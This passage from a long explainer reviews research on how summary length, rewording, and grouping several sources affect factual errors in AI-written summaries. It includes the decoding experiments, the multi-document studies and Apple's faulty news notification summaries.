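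But the instructions changed length, so adjusting for it removes most of what the experiment tested. A user choosing between a short answer and a detailed one needs the unadjusted figures, in which 36% of claims were unsupported in the detailed answers and 18% in the short ones. Answers with no guidance on length scored slightly better than the shortest answers, but with only 50 questions, that difference could be chance.

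Another comparison in the same work went the other way without any adjustment. A prompt that asked for one concise sentence scored 0.613, while one that asked the model to cite a passage for each claim, and to say so if the passages were insufficient, scored 0.774. The second prompt produced longer answers but also encouraged faithfulness, so the gap can't be attributed to length, but it shows that longer answers need not be less faithful.

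### What survives at each length

Other work varies length but measures how much of the source survives. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, borrow a method from information theory. It plots the amount of data kept in a compressed photo or sound file, called the rate, against the damage to the result, called the distortion. Their rate is the number of words in the summary, and their distortion is the share of questions about the source that a model cannot answer correctly from the summary alone.

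GPT-5.2 broke each source into statements and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The lengths of the statements determine the best possible curve of questions answered against summary length. If three statements take 4, 6 and 10 words, a summary needs at least 4 words to answer one question, 10 to answer two and 20 to answer all three. The distance between this curve and a model's curve is how much the model could improve.

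On passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, small models did about as well as large ones in summaries under 300 words, but they gained little from going beyond 500 words. In some cases, fewer questions could be answered from a longer summary than from a shorter one. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or hallucinations in the longer summaries may have confused the model answering the questions. Their measure cannot confirm this, because it counts a wrong answer the same whether the summary left the fact out or got it wrong.

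*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to the ideal experiment on length. Thirteen models summarized the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length. In summaries of clinical trial abstracts, the study's focus and the condition being treated appeared even at 10 words. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries contained about 81% of the facts the researchers looked for, and Llama 3.1's about 71%.

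The study counted only the facts that the summaries kept, not unsupported claims. But the researchers released the models' outputs, well over 100,000 summaries, which someone could check for errors without generating new ones.

None of the experiments above had people count unsupported claims in summaries of the same source at several lengths, from a headline to a full page. There is therefore little direct evidence on very short summaries, and most of it depends on automatic scores. To separate the effects of length and rewording, an experiment would need to keep the source and model fixed and report both the share of wrong claims and the share of summaries with any error. It would also need to measure how much each summary copied, because a model may copy more or less when it has to write less.

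### When the instruction is to be brief

The clearest evidence that a request for brevity can cause errors comes from a test with no source text. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 17 language models resist misinformation. Some questions rested on false premises taken from satirical websites and online forums. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. In the example answer, the model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

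The researchers gave each model either neutral instructions or instructions to answer briefly, with several wordings of each. Three language models then voted on whether each answer was acceptable. The brief instructions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, with drops of up to 20%.

Dora (2025), one of the benchmark's creators, argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a good rebuttal takes space, so a model with little space must either make something up or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. This is plausible, but lack of space cannot be the only cause, because a rebuttal such as "None, the story is satire" is shorter than a made-up agreement. A request for a few words may also suggest to the model that the user wants a name rather than a discussion of the question, though the researchers did not test this.

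It is unclear how far Phare's result applies to summaries. A summarizer has the source and usually has no false premise to reject. The nearest equivalent is an article that repeats a rumour in order to debunk it, where a headline may have room for the rumour but not for the correction. When Levy and colleagues supplied passages and asked for a single sentence, the answers were more faithful than detailed ones, the opposite of what Phare would suggest. Brevity probably does more harm when the model answers from memory alone.

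### Changing the wording without changing the model

Durmus and colleagues point out that a sentence that condenses more of the source has to copy fewer words to stay brief. They also found that errors were more frequent in more abstractive sentences. To isolate the effect of rewording, a researcher has to change how much a summarizer copies while holding everything else constant.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this at the decoding stage. They measured abstractiveness with a score called MINT, which is 1 minus the harmonic mean of five fractions. Four are the shares of the summary's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the source. The fifth is the length of the longest sequence the two texts share, counted as in ROUGE-L, divided by the summary's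 length. The harmonic mean is an average that gives more weight to small values.

The summary "the drug reduced night-time attacks by 18% versus placebo" changes only two expressions in the asthma source. The five fractions are 7/9, 4/8, 2/7, 1/6 and 7/9, their harmonic mean is about 0.36, and MINT is about 64%. The published version also smooths the counts, which changes the result slightly. A few synonyms are therefore enough for a high MINT score, because they break up the long copied sequences.

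During beam search, Dreyer and colleagues multiplied the probability of each candidate summary by a penalty for every stretch f of copied words:

λ(f) = 2^(−|f|² / h²)

Here |f| is the number of words in the copied stretch, and h is the length at which the penalty halves the probability. With h = 4, copying eight words in a row divides the probability by 16. Because the length is squared, copying ten words in a row divides it by about 76, while copying ten separate words reduces it by only about a third. Using 1/λ instead rewards copying.

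The researchers applied this to versions of BART trained on different datasets. For each setting, crowd workers judged whether one sentence from each of 600 summaries was supported by its article. The table gives abstractiveness and the share of supported sentences, both in percent.

| Decoding setting | CNN and Daily Mail: abstractiveness | Supported | XSum: abstractiveness | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
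| Strong reward for copying (h = 1) | not tested | not tested | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Reward for copying (h = 2) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| No change | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Mild penalty for copying (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Strong penalty for copying (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

In both models, summaries with more rewording were less well supported by their source articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the strong penalty raised the share of unsupported sentences from 8.8% to 23.3%. In one set of examples, the article reported that the National Zoo's panda cub had made its debut on a Wednesday, in a five-minute live stream. The most reworded of the three summaries wrongly stated that the cub was born that Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

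The penalty makes the model choose words it considers less likely, so part of the fall in support may come from awkward word choices rather than from rewording itself. The results with the mild penalty are evidence against this. It more than doubled the abstractiveness of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries but lowered support by only four points, and raters who compared informativeness and coherence preferred these summaries to the ordinary ones. The researchers did not try to control length, so the penalty may also have changed it slightly.

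### Being more faithful than a system that copies

If copying raises faithfulness, a method can look better simply because it copies more. To detect this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, trained control models at different levels of abstractiveness and plotted the faithfulness of each one. The resulting trade-off curve shows how faithful an ordinary model is when it copies a given amount. A new method improves what they call effective faithfulness only if it lies above the curve, meaning it is more faithful than a control that copies the same amount.

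Suppose a baseline is 80% faithful and takes 70% of its words from the source, while a new method is 88% faithful and takes 85%. Suppose also that a control, trained in the ordinary way on examples that copy more, takes 85% of its words from the source and is 90% faithful. The new method is more faithful than the baseline but less faithful than the control, which copies just as much.

When Ladhak and colleagues applied the test, recently proposed methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat the control. They then trained a selector to choose the most faithful and abstractive summary of a document. On two datasets, human judges found the selector's summaries more faithful than the baseline's, even though they were also more abstractive, and the selector also beat the control. *Faithful or Extractive?* notes that the test is less useful for datasets whose summaries all copy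 to about the same degree. The same idea could work for length, using a curve of how faithful an ordinary model is at each summary length.

Dreyer and colleagues chose a simpler correction, a single score, (2F + A) / 3, that weights support (F) twice as heavily as abstractiveness (A). These weights are arbitrary. A program that copied everything would have F = 100 and A = 0 and score 66.7, the same as BART on CNN and Daily Mail with no change to the decoder. Under this score, BART's rewording therefore exactly offsets its loss of accuracy.

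Copying may also explain why language models can hallucinate less after some of their weights are removed. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared language models with versions from which they had removed half of the weights to save computing power. The smaller versions were worse at predicting ordinary text but hallucinated less when summarizing. Their summaries also shared more wording with the source, and the researchers suggest this as a reason. The lower hallucination rate doesn't show that removing weights makes a model understand documents better.

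Training a model to be faithful can also teach it to copy. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) compares methods of training models to write long answers from retrieved documents. Two of these methods made Llama models copy more than the original models did on every test collection. When the researchers penalized copying, the models wrote 56% to 89% as many words as the originals. Copying and brevity are both easy ways to raise a faithfulness score, so penalizing one may encourage the other. The paper's own method produced longer answers with less copying on collections that the models had not trained on.

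### XSum against CNN and Daily Mail

One-sentence summaries from models trained on XSum contain far more errors than the longer summaries from models trained on CNN and Daily Mail. Dreyer and colleagues found that, with an unmodified decoder, the article supported 45.3% of the XSum model's sentences and 91.2% of the CNN and Daily Mail model's. In AggreFact, which counts whole summaries rather than sentences, people judged 89.8% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries faithful.

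The number of claims per summary does not explain the gap between CNN and XSum. The workers judged one sentence per summary, so longer summaries had no more chances to be marked unsupported. If each sentence in a three-sentence CNN summary has an independent 91.2% chance of being supported, the whole summary is supported about 76% of the time, still far more often than the single XSum sentence.

Rewording explains part of the accuracy gap between the CNN and Daily Mail model and the XSum model. Dreyer and colleagues used the trend lines through their results to estimate that, at 50% abstractiveness, the CNN and Daily Mail model would get 84.4% of sentences right and the XSum model 56.7%. The gap shrinks from about 46 points to 28, so differences in rewording account for roughly 40% of it. The XSum figure is slightly uncertain because it is extrapolated, since even the strongest reward for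 copying only brought that model down to 56% abstractiveness.

The remaining 28 points cannot simply be attributed to length, because the datasets differ in many other ways. The figures for CNN and Daily Mail articles and references come from two samples that Chrysostomou and colleagues used.

| | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Average article length in words | 431 | 575 and 408 |
| Average reference length in words | 23 | 65 in both |
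| Compression ratio | about 19 | about 9 and 6 |
| Form of the reference | One sentence | Several bullet points |
| Abstractiveness of the references (MINT) | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| The article's opening sentence | Removed to serve as the reference | Still in the source |
| Training examples | 204,045 | 287,227 |

The missing opening sentence probably matters a great deal, because its absence trains a model to add facts that its source lacks. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied only how much of the source the model could see. They trained two versions of BART on Multi-News, which pairs groups of news articles with summaries written by editors. One version read up to 800 words of each group and the other up to 500. At 50% abstractiveness, 68.9% of the 800-word version's sentences were supported, compared with 64.4% for the 500-word version. They attribute the difference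 to the reference summaries, which may include material that the shorter limit cut off.

The choice of model matters too. BERTSum, an older system, was about as abstractive on XSum as BART, at 82.8% compared with 80.2%. But the source articles supported only 36.8% of BERTSum's sentences, compared with 45.3% of BART's.

The gap disappears when models follow an instruction instead of being trained on either dataset. In the comparison by Janakiraman and Ghoraani, summaries of XSum articles averaged 0.480 on SummaCConv and summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged 0.426. The quality ratings were almost the same, at 4.55 and 4.57. Because the models had the same target lengths for both collections, the test removes the differences in reference style and summary length together and cannot separate their effects. A 50-token target is also about twice the length of an XSum reference. But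 the test shows that the BBC articles, even without their opening sentences, are no harder to summarize faithfully than the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

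## What happens when several items share one summary

There are two common ways to ask a model for short summaries of several sources. In merging, the model writes one summary of them all, such as a paragraph on what five clinical trials found. In batching, the model gets all the sources in one prompt and writes a separate summary of each, as in a list of headlines.

A single claim in a merged summary can depend on several sources. Suppose three trials tested an asthma drug. "The drug cut attacks in all three trials" is wrong if even one found no benefit. If a summarizer reads each trial correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three only 86% of the time. When each item in a batch gets its own summary, that summary should be no harder to write than it would be alone. It may still be worse if the model carries a fact from one item into another's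 summary, or has fewer words for each.

### Counting errors in a batch

Errors add up across the items in a batch as they do across the claims in a summary. If each item is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a batch of n items contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Items in the batch | Batches with an error if 5% of items are wrong | Batches with an error if 10% of items are wrong |
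|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |

Batching harms accuracy only if it raises the error rate per item. If a summarizer gets 5% of items wrong when it handles them one at a time, about 40% of sets of ten separate summaries will contain an error, so the same rate in ten-item batches shows no harm from batching. But if 27% of three-item batches contained an error, the rate per item would have doubled to about 10%.

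To measure such a rise, a researcher can summarize the same items alone and in batches, with the same word limit for each item, and compare the share summarized incorrectly. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, each condition needs about 430 items for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

Counting faulty batches can also hide a real effect, because errors may cluster. For example, a model that swaps the names in two items gets both wrong. If 10% of items were wrong but errors always came in pairs, only 41% of ten-item batches would contain an error, about the same as if 5% of items were wrong independently.

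### Apple's news notifications

The best-known errors in grouped summaries came from Apple Intelligence, which can combine several notifications from the same app. In December 2024, the week it reached the UK, it condensed three BBC News alerts into 19 words, beginning with "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, but he had not shot himself. The other two items, "Syrian mother hopes Assad pays the price" and "South Korea police raid Yoon Suk Yeol's office", were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

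The summary seems to be a batch, since semicolons separate three unrelated stories. Each story got about six words, while the BBC sentences in XSum average 23 words per story.

A similar error had appeared on 21 November, in a notification that grouped three New York Times stories. One part read "Netanyahu arrested", but the story was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, so leaving out the warrant changed the claim. A journalist at ProPublica drew attention to a screenshot of the notification, which BBC News could not verify. In both notifications, the disputed item was the shortest of the three.

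Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, lists several more. One summary announced that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final he had not yet played. Another described the tennis player Rafael Nadal as gay and Brazilian, though Pearl notes that he is Spanish. In January 2025, a summary of Washington Post alerts wrongly reported that Pete Hegseth had lost his job as defence secretary and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio to their posts. Several errors in one notification would be rare if errors were infrequent and independent, but people are also most likely to share notifications with several errors.

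The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was not enough. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Summaries for other apps remained but now appeared in italics. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* adds that Apple labelled the feature a beta, warned that it could make mistakes and let users turn summaries off from the lock screen.

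The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No summarizer could meet that standard. Even an error rate of one item in 10,000 would produce about 100 errors per million items summarized.

The news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. According to Ars Technica, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, users now chose separately whether to summarize news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all others. Anyone who turned on the news category saw a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". The Apple news site 9to5Mac also described a label reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" and a prompt asking whether to continue summarizing groups of notifications from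 the app.

The test version still produced odd results. In an example from heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, Apple's model reduced five news items to three fragments, including "smell and age intelligence". heise online considered the content true but hard to understand. The BBC had asked Apple not to bring the feature back.

Apple released iOS 26 to the public in September 2025. A month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that its writer had found no reports of new controversies. He had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18, across all his apps, and could not recall any since the feature returned. This is one person's memory, though the lack of public complaints is consistent with it. Apple revealed little about what it had changed in the model.

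News summaries still carried the red warning in August 2026, according to Pearl. Apple had released iOS 27 by 18 September, when Christoffel (2026) listed its additions in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*. The iOS 27 instructions in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still describe summaries of "long or stacked notifications" and explain how to choose which apps to include. They mention neither news apps nor a warning.

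*Apple Signs Deals With AP, BBC, and Other Publishers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the BBC and other publishers agreed in November 2026 to supply news to Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. Siri AI is a different feature, which answers questions and links to its sources. Apple may also redesign notifications in iOS 28, but AppleInsider's *iOS 28 will either fix notification abuse or make it all worse* (2026) gives no details.

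The Mangione case cannot show whether grouping caused the error. The word limit alone might have caused it, or the small size of the model, which runs on the phone itself according to Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models. Apple's model also makes mistakes without grouping, since it invented associations while summarizing single messages in tests by AI Forensics. Another possible cause, according to heise online, is that the model sees only the notification and not the article, so it has no other information to use when an alert is short and ambiguous.

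BBC News published the faulty summary but not the three alerts behind it, so readers cannot check whether the alerts' wording contributed to the error. The overall error rate is also unknown. Apple has not disclosed how many complaints it received, and shared screenshots are not a fair sample because people share summaries that are wrong. Apple could test the effect of grouping by giving the same model the same alerts alone and in groups, with the same number of words per alert.

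### Merging two to ten documents

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, ran a more controlled test of merging. They used an existing collection of artificial news articles and conversations, each about 750 words long and generated to contain points from a list, so they knew which points each document made. They drew 500 combinations each of two, three, four, five and ten documents.

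Five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) then summarized in bullet points what each set contained about a given subtopic. GPT-4o mini compared each bullet with the known points on the subtopic. A bullet that did not even partly match any of them counted as hallucinated.

Average hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. As the number of documents grew from two to ten, the rate changed by at most about five percentage points for most models, although Gemini's rose by up to ten points. Recall, the share of known points that a summary covered, clearly fell.

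An invented example shows how recall can fall while the hallucination rate stays the same:

| Documents | Known points on the subtopic | Bullets written | Bullets that match | Recall | Bullets counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 40% | 33% |

With ten documents, the summarizer writes more bullets than with fewer, but not nearly enough to cover the added material. Belem and colleagues found this pattern, and recall fell along with the ratio of bullets written to known points. They had not told the models how many points to write.

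The study therefore gives little sign that merging more documents makes each point less reliable. However, its smallest set had two documents, so it would not detect a jump in errors between summarizing one document and merging two.

The rates of 45% and 75% also greatly overstate how much the models made up. A true bullet about a different subtopic counted as hallucinated because it matched none of the points on the requested subtopic. So did a vague opening remark. To see what the label covered, the researchers read more than 700 bullets from summaries of two documents, alongside the documents themselves, and sorted the errors into four types:

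- Pedantic: the bullet is correct but adds nothing, for example by restating the subtopic.
- Instruction inconsistency: the bullet is off the subtopic, repeats another or breaks some other instruction.
- Context inconsistency: the bullet distorts a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim.
- Fabrication: the documents contradict the bullet or do not support it.

The table gives the percentage of each model's errors on news articles that fell into each type. One error can belong to several types.

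| Model | Pedantic | Instruction | Context | Fabrication | Errors examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 39 | 19 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 53 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79 | 23 | 11 | 9 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 72 | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 53 | 87 | 36 | 3 | 60 |

Only distorted details and fabrications make a summary unfaithful in the usual sense. Across the five models, they account for at most about a quarter of the 218 errors. If the same share applied to the highest error rate on news, 45%, about 12% of bullets would be unfaithful. This estimate is rough because the researchers read only summaries of two documents, but it is much closer to the error rates in single-document studies.

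Two other details suggest that many flagged bullets had support. The researchers traced some of them to particular documents by finding copied 50-character strings, and a bullet containing such a string is unlikely to be entirely invented. They found that most false alarms came from bullets that combined two ideas, because the judge compared each bullet with one known point at a time. The scoring was also lenient in counting partial matches as correct. Treating them as errors would barely change the news results but would change the conversation results by about 30%.

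In a second test, the researchers asked the models to summarize only the points that appeared in more than one document. People often want this because a report from several sources is more credible. The models wrote shorter summaries, but their average hallucination rate rose by 10.5% for news and 4.2% for conversations. In the hand-checked news summaries, 59% to 67% of each model's errors were points that appeared in only one document.

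These errors are more serious than the off-topic ones. A bullet such as "customers complained about the battery" may be faithful to one article, but in a list of points that several articles supposedly share, it falsely implies that other articles reported the same complaints. Checking each bullet against the combined text would miss this error.

The researchers also asked for summaries of subtopics that were related to the documents but absent from them, using 250 modified examples. They told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. Llama did best, giving that answer 71% of the time on news. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it only 21% of the time on conversations, and GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases.

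Models became much less likely to decline to write a summary as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations, though Llama's refusal rate fell by less than eight points. A larger set probably contains more material that resembles the requested subtopic. The experiment recorded only whether a model declined, not the content of its summaries, so some of the unwanted summaries may have consisted of true but irrelevant statements.

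**Removing bad points afterwards.** The researchers tried to repair two-document summaries by GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. They either kept only the first five bullets or used a language model to remove bullets that were redundant, strayed from the subtopic or only paraphrased it. They scored the results with F1, which here combines recall with the share of bullets that match a known point.

None of the methods changed F1 by more than three points. Keeping only the first five bullets worked best and raised GPT-4o's score on news by 2.5 points, probably because later bullets were less accurate. Off-topic bullets were a common error, but removing them lowered that score by 2.6 points, which suggests that the filter also removed good bullets. The methods reduced hallucinated content by up to seven points but also removed up to 6% of the relevant information.

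### Many items in one prompt

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested much larger numbers of items, though not with summaries. Sixteen models performed eight simple tasks, such as counting positive film reviews or adding up the answers to arithmetic problems, on 2 to 2,000 items in a single prompt. Chen and colleagues kept only the items that every model had got right when given one at a time, so hard items could not explain the failures. A run succeeded only if the final total was exactly right.

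Except in arithmetic, the models' combined success rate was above 60% with fewer than 50 items. Success dropped noticeably above 200 items, and no model reached 40% at 1,000 or more. GPT-5 had the best average across all sizes, at 82%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 60%. Models released since the tests in early 2026 may perform well with more items.

A collapse like this does not require the error rate per item to rise, because the success rate counts whole batches:

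| Items | Probability of no errors if 0.25% of items are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 200 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

The models had got every item right alone, so their failures show that processing many items together does cause some errors. But the effect per item may be very small, and part of it comes from adding up the final total. When Chen and colleagues asked twelve of the cheaper models to answer for each item before giving the total, they found errors in both the individual answers and the addition. Only the errors in individual answers are relevant to writing summaries in batches, which involves no addition.

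In some models, those errors were clustered. In failed runs, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got five or six. A user who spot-checks a few items from a long batch could therefore find no errors in one run and many in the next.

The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Its rank correlation with success was −0.61, compared with −0.37 for length. Since more items also make a longer prompt, the researchers tried to separate the two. They added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens but barely changed success. These sentences were repeated remarks about green grass and blue sky, which are probably easier to ignore than real content. The researchers avoided this weakness in a second test, which compared long and short items while keeping the number fixed. The correlations between length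 and success were only −0.05 to 0.12, and all of them could easily be chance.

Some models also left items out. This happened in 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always with 500 items or more, and the model suggested smaller batches in only 27 of those 171 runs. Counting the summaries is a minimum check when requesting hundreds at once.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to summarization, where an answer can be useful without being exact. If the results do apply, a batch of three headlines is far smaller than the batches on which performance collapsed, which is another reason to doubt that grouping alone explains the Apple errors.

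### When an omission looks like an invention

*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the business software company ServiceNow, reports what looks like a large effect of summarizing several documents together. Five models first wrote a summary of each document, with no word limit. They then wrote a single summary of under 100 words for each group of related documents. The documents came from two collections, one of earnings calls and financial reports and the other of US government reports and bills.

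GPT-4.1 rated the summaries for hallucination from 1 to 10, where 10 meant no hallucination. Every model averaged between 9.97 and 10 on single documents. The averages fell to between 3.6 and 7.0 on groups of documents.

Fahimi and colleagues argue that the judge penalized the short summaries for leaving out details, and that the models had not started making things up. In their example, a summary mentioned that a permit program "was amended", while the longer text it was judged against named the law and the year. The summary is faithful but less specific, and the judge could mistake the missing detail for a lack of support.

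This is plausible, and the judge's instructions may have encouraged it. The judge scored faithfulness in the same response, and a top score required "no distortions or omissions of information that is present", a standard that a summary of under 100 words could never meet. The definition of hallucination did not include omissions, but a judge that has just marked a summary down for them may be influenced by that when it scores hallucination next.

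Other results in the study provide a partial test. GPT-4.1 also scored the grouped summaries in more detail by breaking the source into facts, which gave a fact-level faithfulness score and a coverage score (the share of the source's key facts that appear in the summary). The paper averages both scores over the two collections.

| Model | Hallucination score, financial groups | Hallucination score, government groups | Fact-level faithfulness | Facts covered |
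|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Internal-S (ServiceNow) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Internal-L (ServiceNow) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The explanation holds up well for the three public models. Their fact-level faithfulness was between 0.96 and 0.99, which does not fit hallucination scores of four or five out of ten. The same models scored between 0.95 and 0.98 when they summarized single contracts elsewhere in the study. The documents were different, but there is no sign that merging made these models less faithful.

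For ServiceNow's own two models, however, omission cannot be the only cause of the drop, because about a fifth of one model's facts and a quarter of the other's are unfaithful. Fahimi and colleagues nevertheless write that faithfulness "stays high" and attribute the drop to omission for all five models. They report no fact-level scores for these two models on single documents, so we can't tell whether merging caused the errors or the models make them anyway.

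The omission explanation also doesn't account for the differences between models. If the judge mainly punished missing details, summaries that kept more facts should have scored better. Claude's covered 54% of the facts and Internal-L's only 29%, yet Internal-L got the better hallucination score on both collections. Internal-L also had the lowest fact-level faithfulness, so a judge that detected invented facts should have rated it worst. The judge's scores for grouped summaries tracked neither omission nor invention very well. Internal-L broke the word limit most often, and the judge may simply have scored longer summaries higher.

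The researchers also read 30 of the low-scoring summaries but do not report how many contained an invented claim. Even if none of the 30 did, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

It is also unclear what text the judge checked the summaries against. According to one appendix, it compared each grouped summary with two single-document summaries joined together, about 450 to 600 words in all. According to another, it received only the original document. If it read the joined summaries, it could have marked down a true fact that the grouped summary took from the documents but the single-document summaries had left out. That would also be a false alarm, but one caused by an omission from the text used for checking, not from the summary under review.

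The experiment cannot separate the effect of merging items from the effect of brevity, because the grouped summaries had a word limit and the single ones did not. When Fahimi and colleagues removed the limit from the grouped summaries, the best model's overall score, an average of four ratings that include hallucination, fell from 6.7 to 5.8 on the government documents and from 6.8 to 5.8 on the financial ones. If lost detail had caused the low scores, longer summaries should have recovered some of the drop. But the new prompt also asked for a different kind of summary, aimed at service agents, and the paper does not report how long the results were. The researchers conclude that the comparison does not isolate the effect of either the wording or the length.

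A cleaner experiment would summarize the same documents one at a time and in groups, each with and without a 100-word limit, and have a judge check every claim against the originals. If single-document summaries were less faithful with the limit, that would suggest brevity causes errors, and if group summaries of the same length were even less faithful, that would suggest merging adds more.

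## Whether copying from the source helps

A program that copies whole sentences from the source cannot misspell a name, change a number or drop a "may". Extractive summaries therefore look faithful by design, since a text entails each of its own sentences. But this argument applies only to each sentence on its own, and only when the summary has room for a whole sentence.

### How a program picks sentences

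Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, describe the usual methods of summarizing a document by copying its sentences. Older programs scored each sentence on features such as its position, its length, how often its words occur in the document and whether it contains names, then printed the highest-scoring sentences. Most later neural programs read the document in order and label each sentence "keep" or "drop", taking their earlier choices into account.

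A program that chooses sentences by word counts can choose the wrong one. One BBC article in XSum is about a small plane that came down on a beach near Lisbon and killed two people. "Plane" appears nine times in the article and "beach" four times, but only two sentences contain both words. One is about a witness who saw the plane flying low, and the other is about a man who tweeted photos and said the plane had missed his son by metres. A program that scored sentences by these two words alone would choose one of them, and neither mentions the deaths. A program that favoured early sentences would do better, because the article's second sentence reports the deaths.

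### When a whole sentence is too long

That second sentence has 21 words, so it would fit the 23-word average of XSum references but not a ten-word notification. Cutting it to "A middle-aged man and a young girl died" meets the limit but omits any mention of the plane and the attribution to the National Maritime Authority. Dropping an attribution is one of the unsafe deletions, so trimming a copied sentence brings back the risks that copying was meant to avoid.

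Even with 23 words to spend, no sentence in the article could replace the one the BBC journalist wrote, because its facts are scattered:

| Fact in the journalist's sentence | Where the article has it |
|---|---|
| A man and a child died | The second sentence |
| It was a light aircraft | A late sentence about video footage, as "a small recreational plane" |
| It made an emergency landing | A sentence about the victims sunbathing, and the last sentence |
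| It landed on a beach | The first sentence and several others |
| This happened in Portugal | Nowhere, though the article mentions Lisbon |

XSum references also reuse few phrases from their articles. Narayan and colleagues found that 98% of the four-word sequences in the references were missing from the articles, compared with 80% for CNN. This is why even the article sentence closest to the reference scores only about 30 on ROUGE-1. The best selection scores 50 on CNN and 55 on Daily Mail, where a program may pick several sentences.

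To test how much readers learn from each kind of summary, the researchers wrote two questions about each of 50 articles, based only on the journalist's sentence. Participants then answered them from a system's summary without seeing the article.

| Summary of XSum articles | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First remaining sentence of the article | 16.3 | 1.6 | 12.0 | not tested |
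| Best single sentence | 29.8 | 8.8 | 22.7 | 15.7% |
| PtGen, which can copy words | 29.7 | 9.2 | 23.2 | 21.4% |
| TConvS2S | 31.9 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 46.1% |
| The journalist's sentence | – | – | – | 97.2% |

The questions favour the journalist, who could use facts that the rest of the article lacks. The "best" sentence is also only the one that shares the most words with the reference, and an editor might choose a different one. For the article on the London mayoral race, it was a sentence naming the Liberal Democrat, Green and UKIP candidates, while the journalist wrote about the Conservative, Zac Goldsmith. The copied sentence is completely faithful to the article, but it doesn't answer either question.

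Participants answered nearly three times as many questions from TConvS2S's summaries as from the best copied sentences, but annotators later found hallucinations in 78.5% of TConvS2S's summaries. Readers who compared the summaries for informativeness and fluency did not significantly prefer TConvS2S to the copied sentence. For one-sentence summaries, then, pure copying is less likely to introduce hallucinations but loses much of the content.

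A system that can copy from the source does not always do so. PtGen copied only 4% of its four-word sequences when trained on XSum, but more than 85% when trained on CNN and Daily Mail. This helps explain why its XSum summaries were no more faithful than those of competing systems.

### When a sentence loses its context

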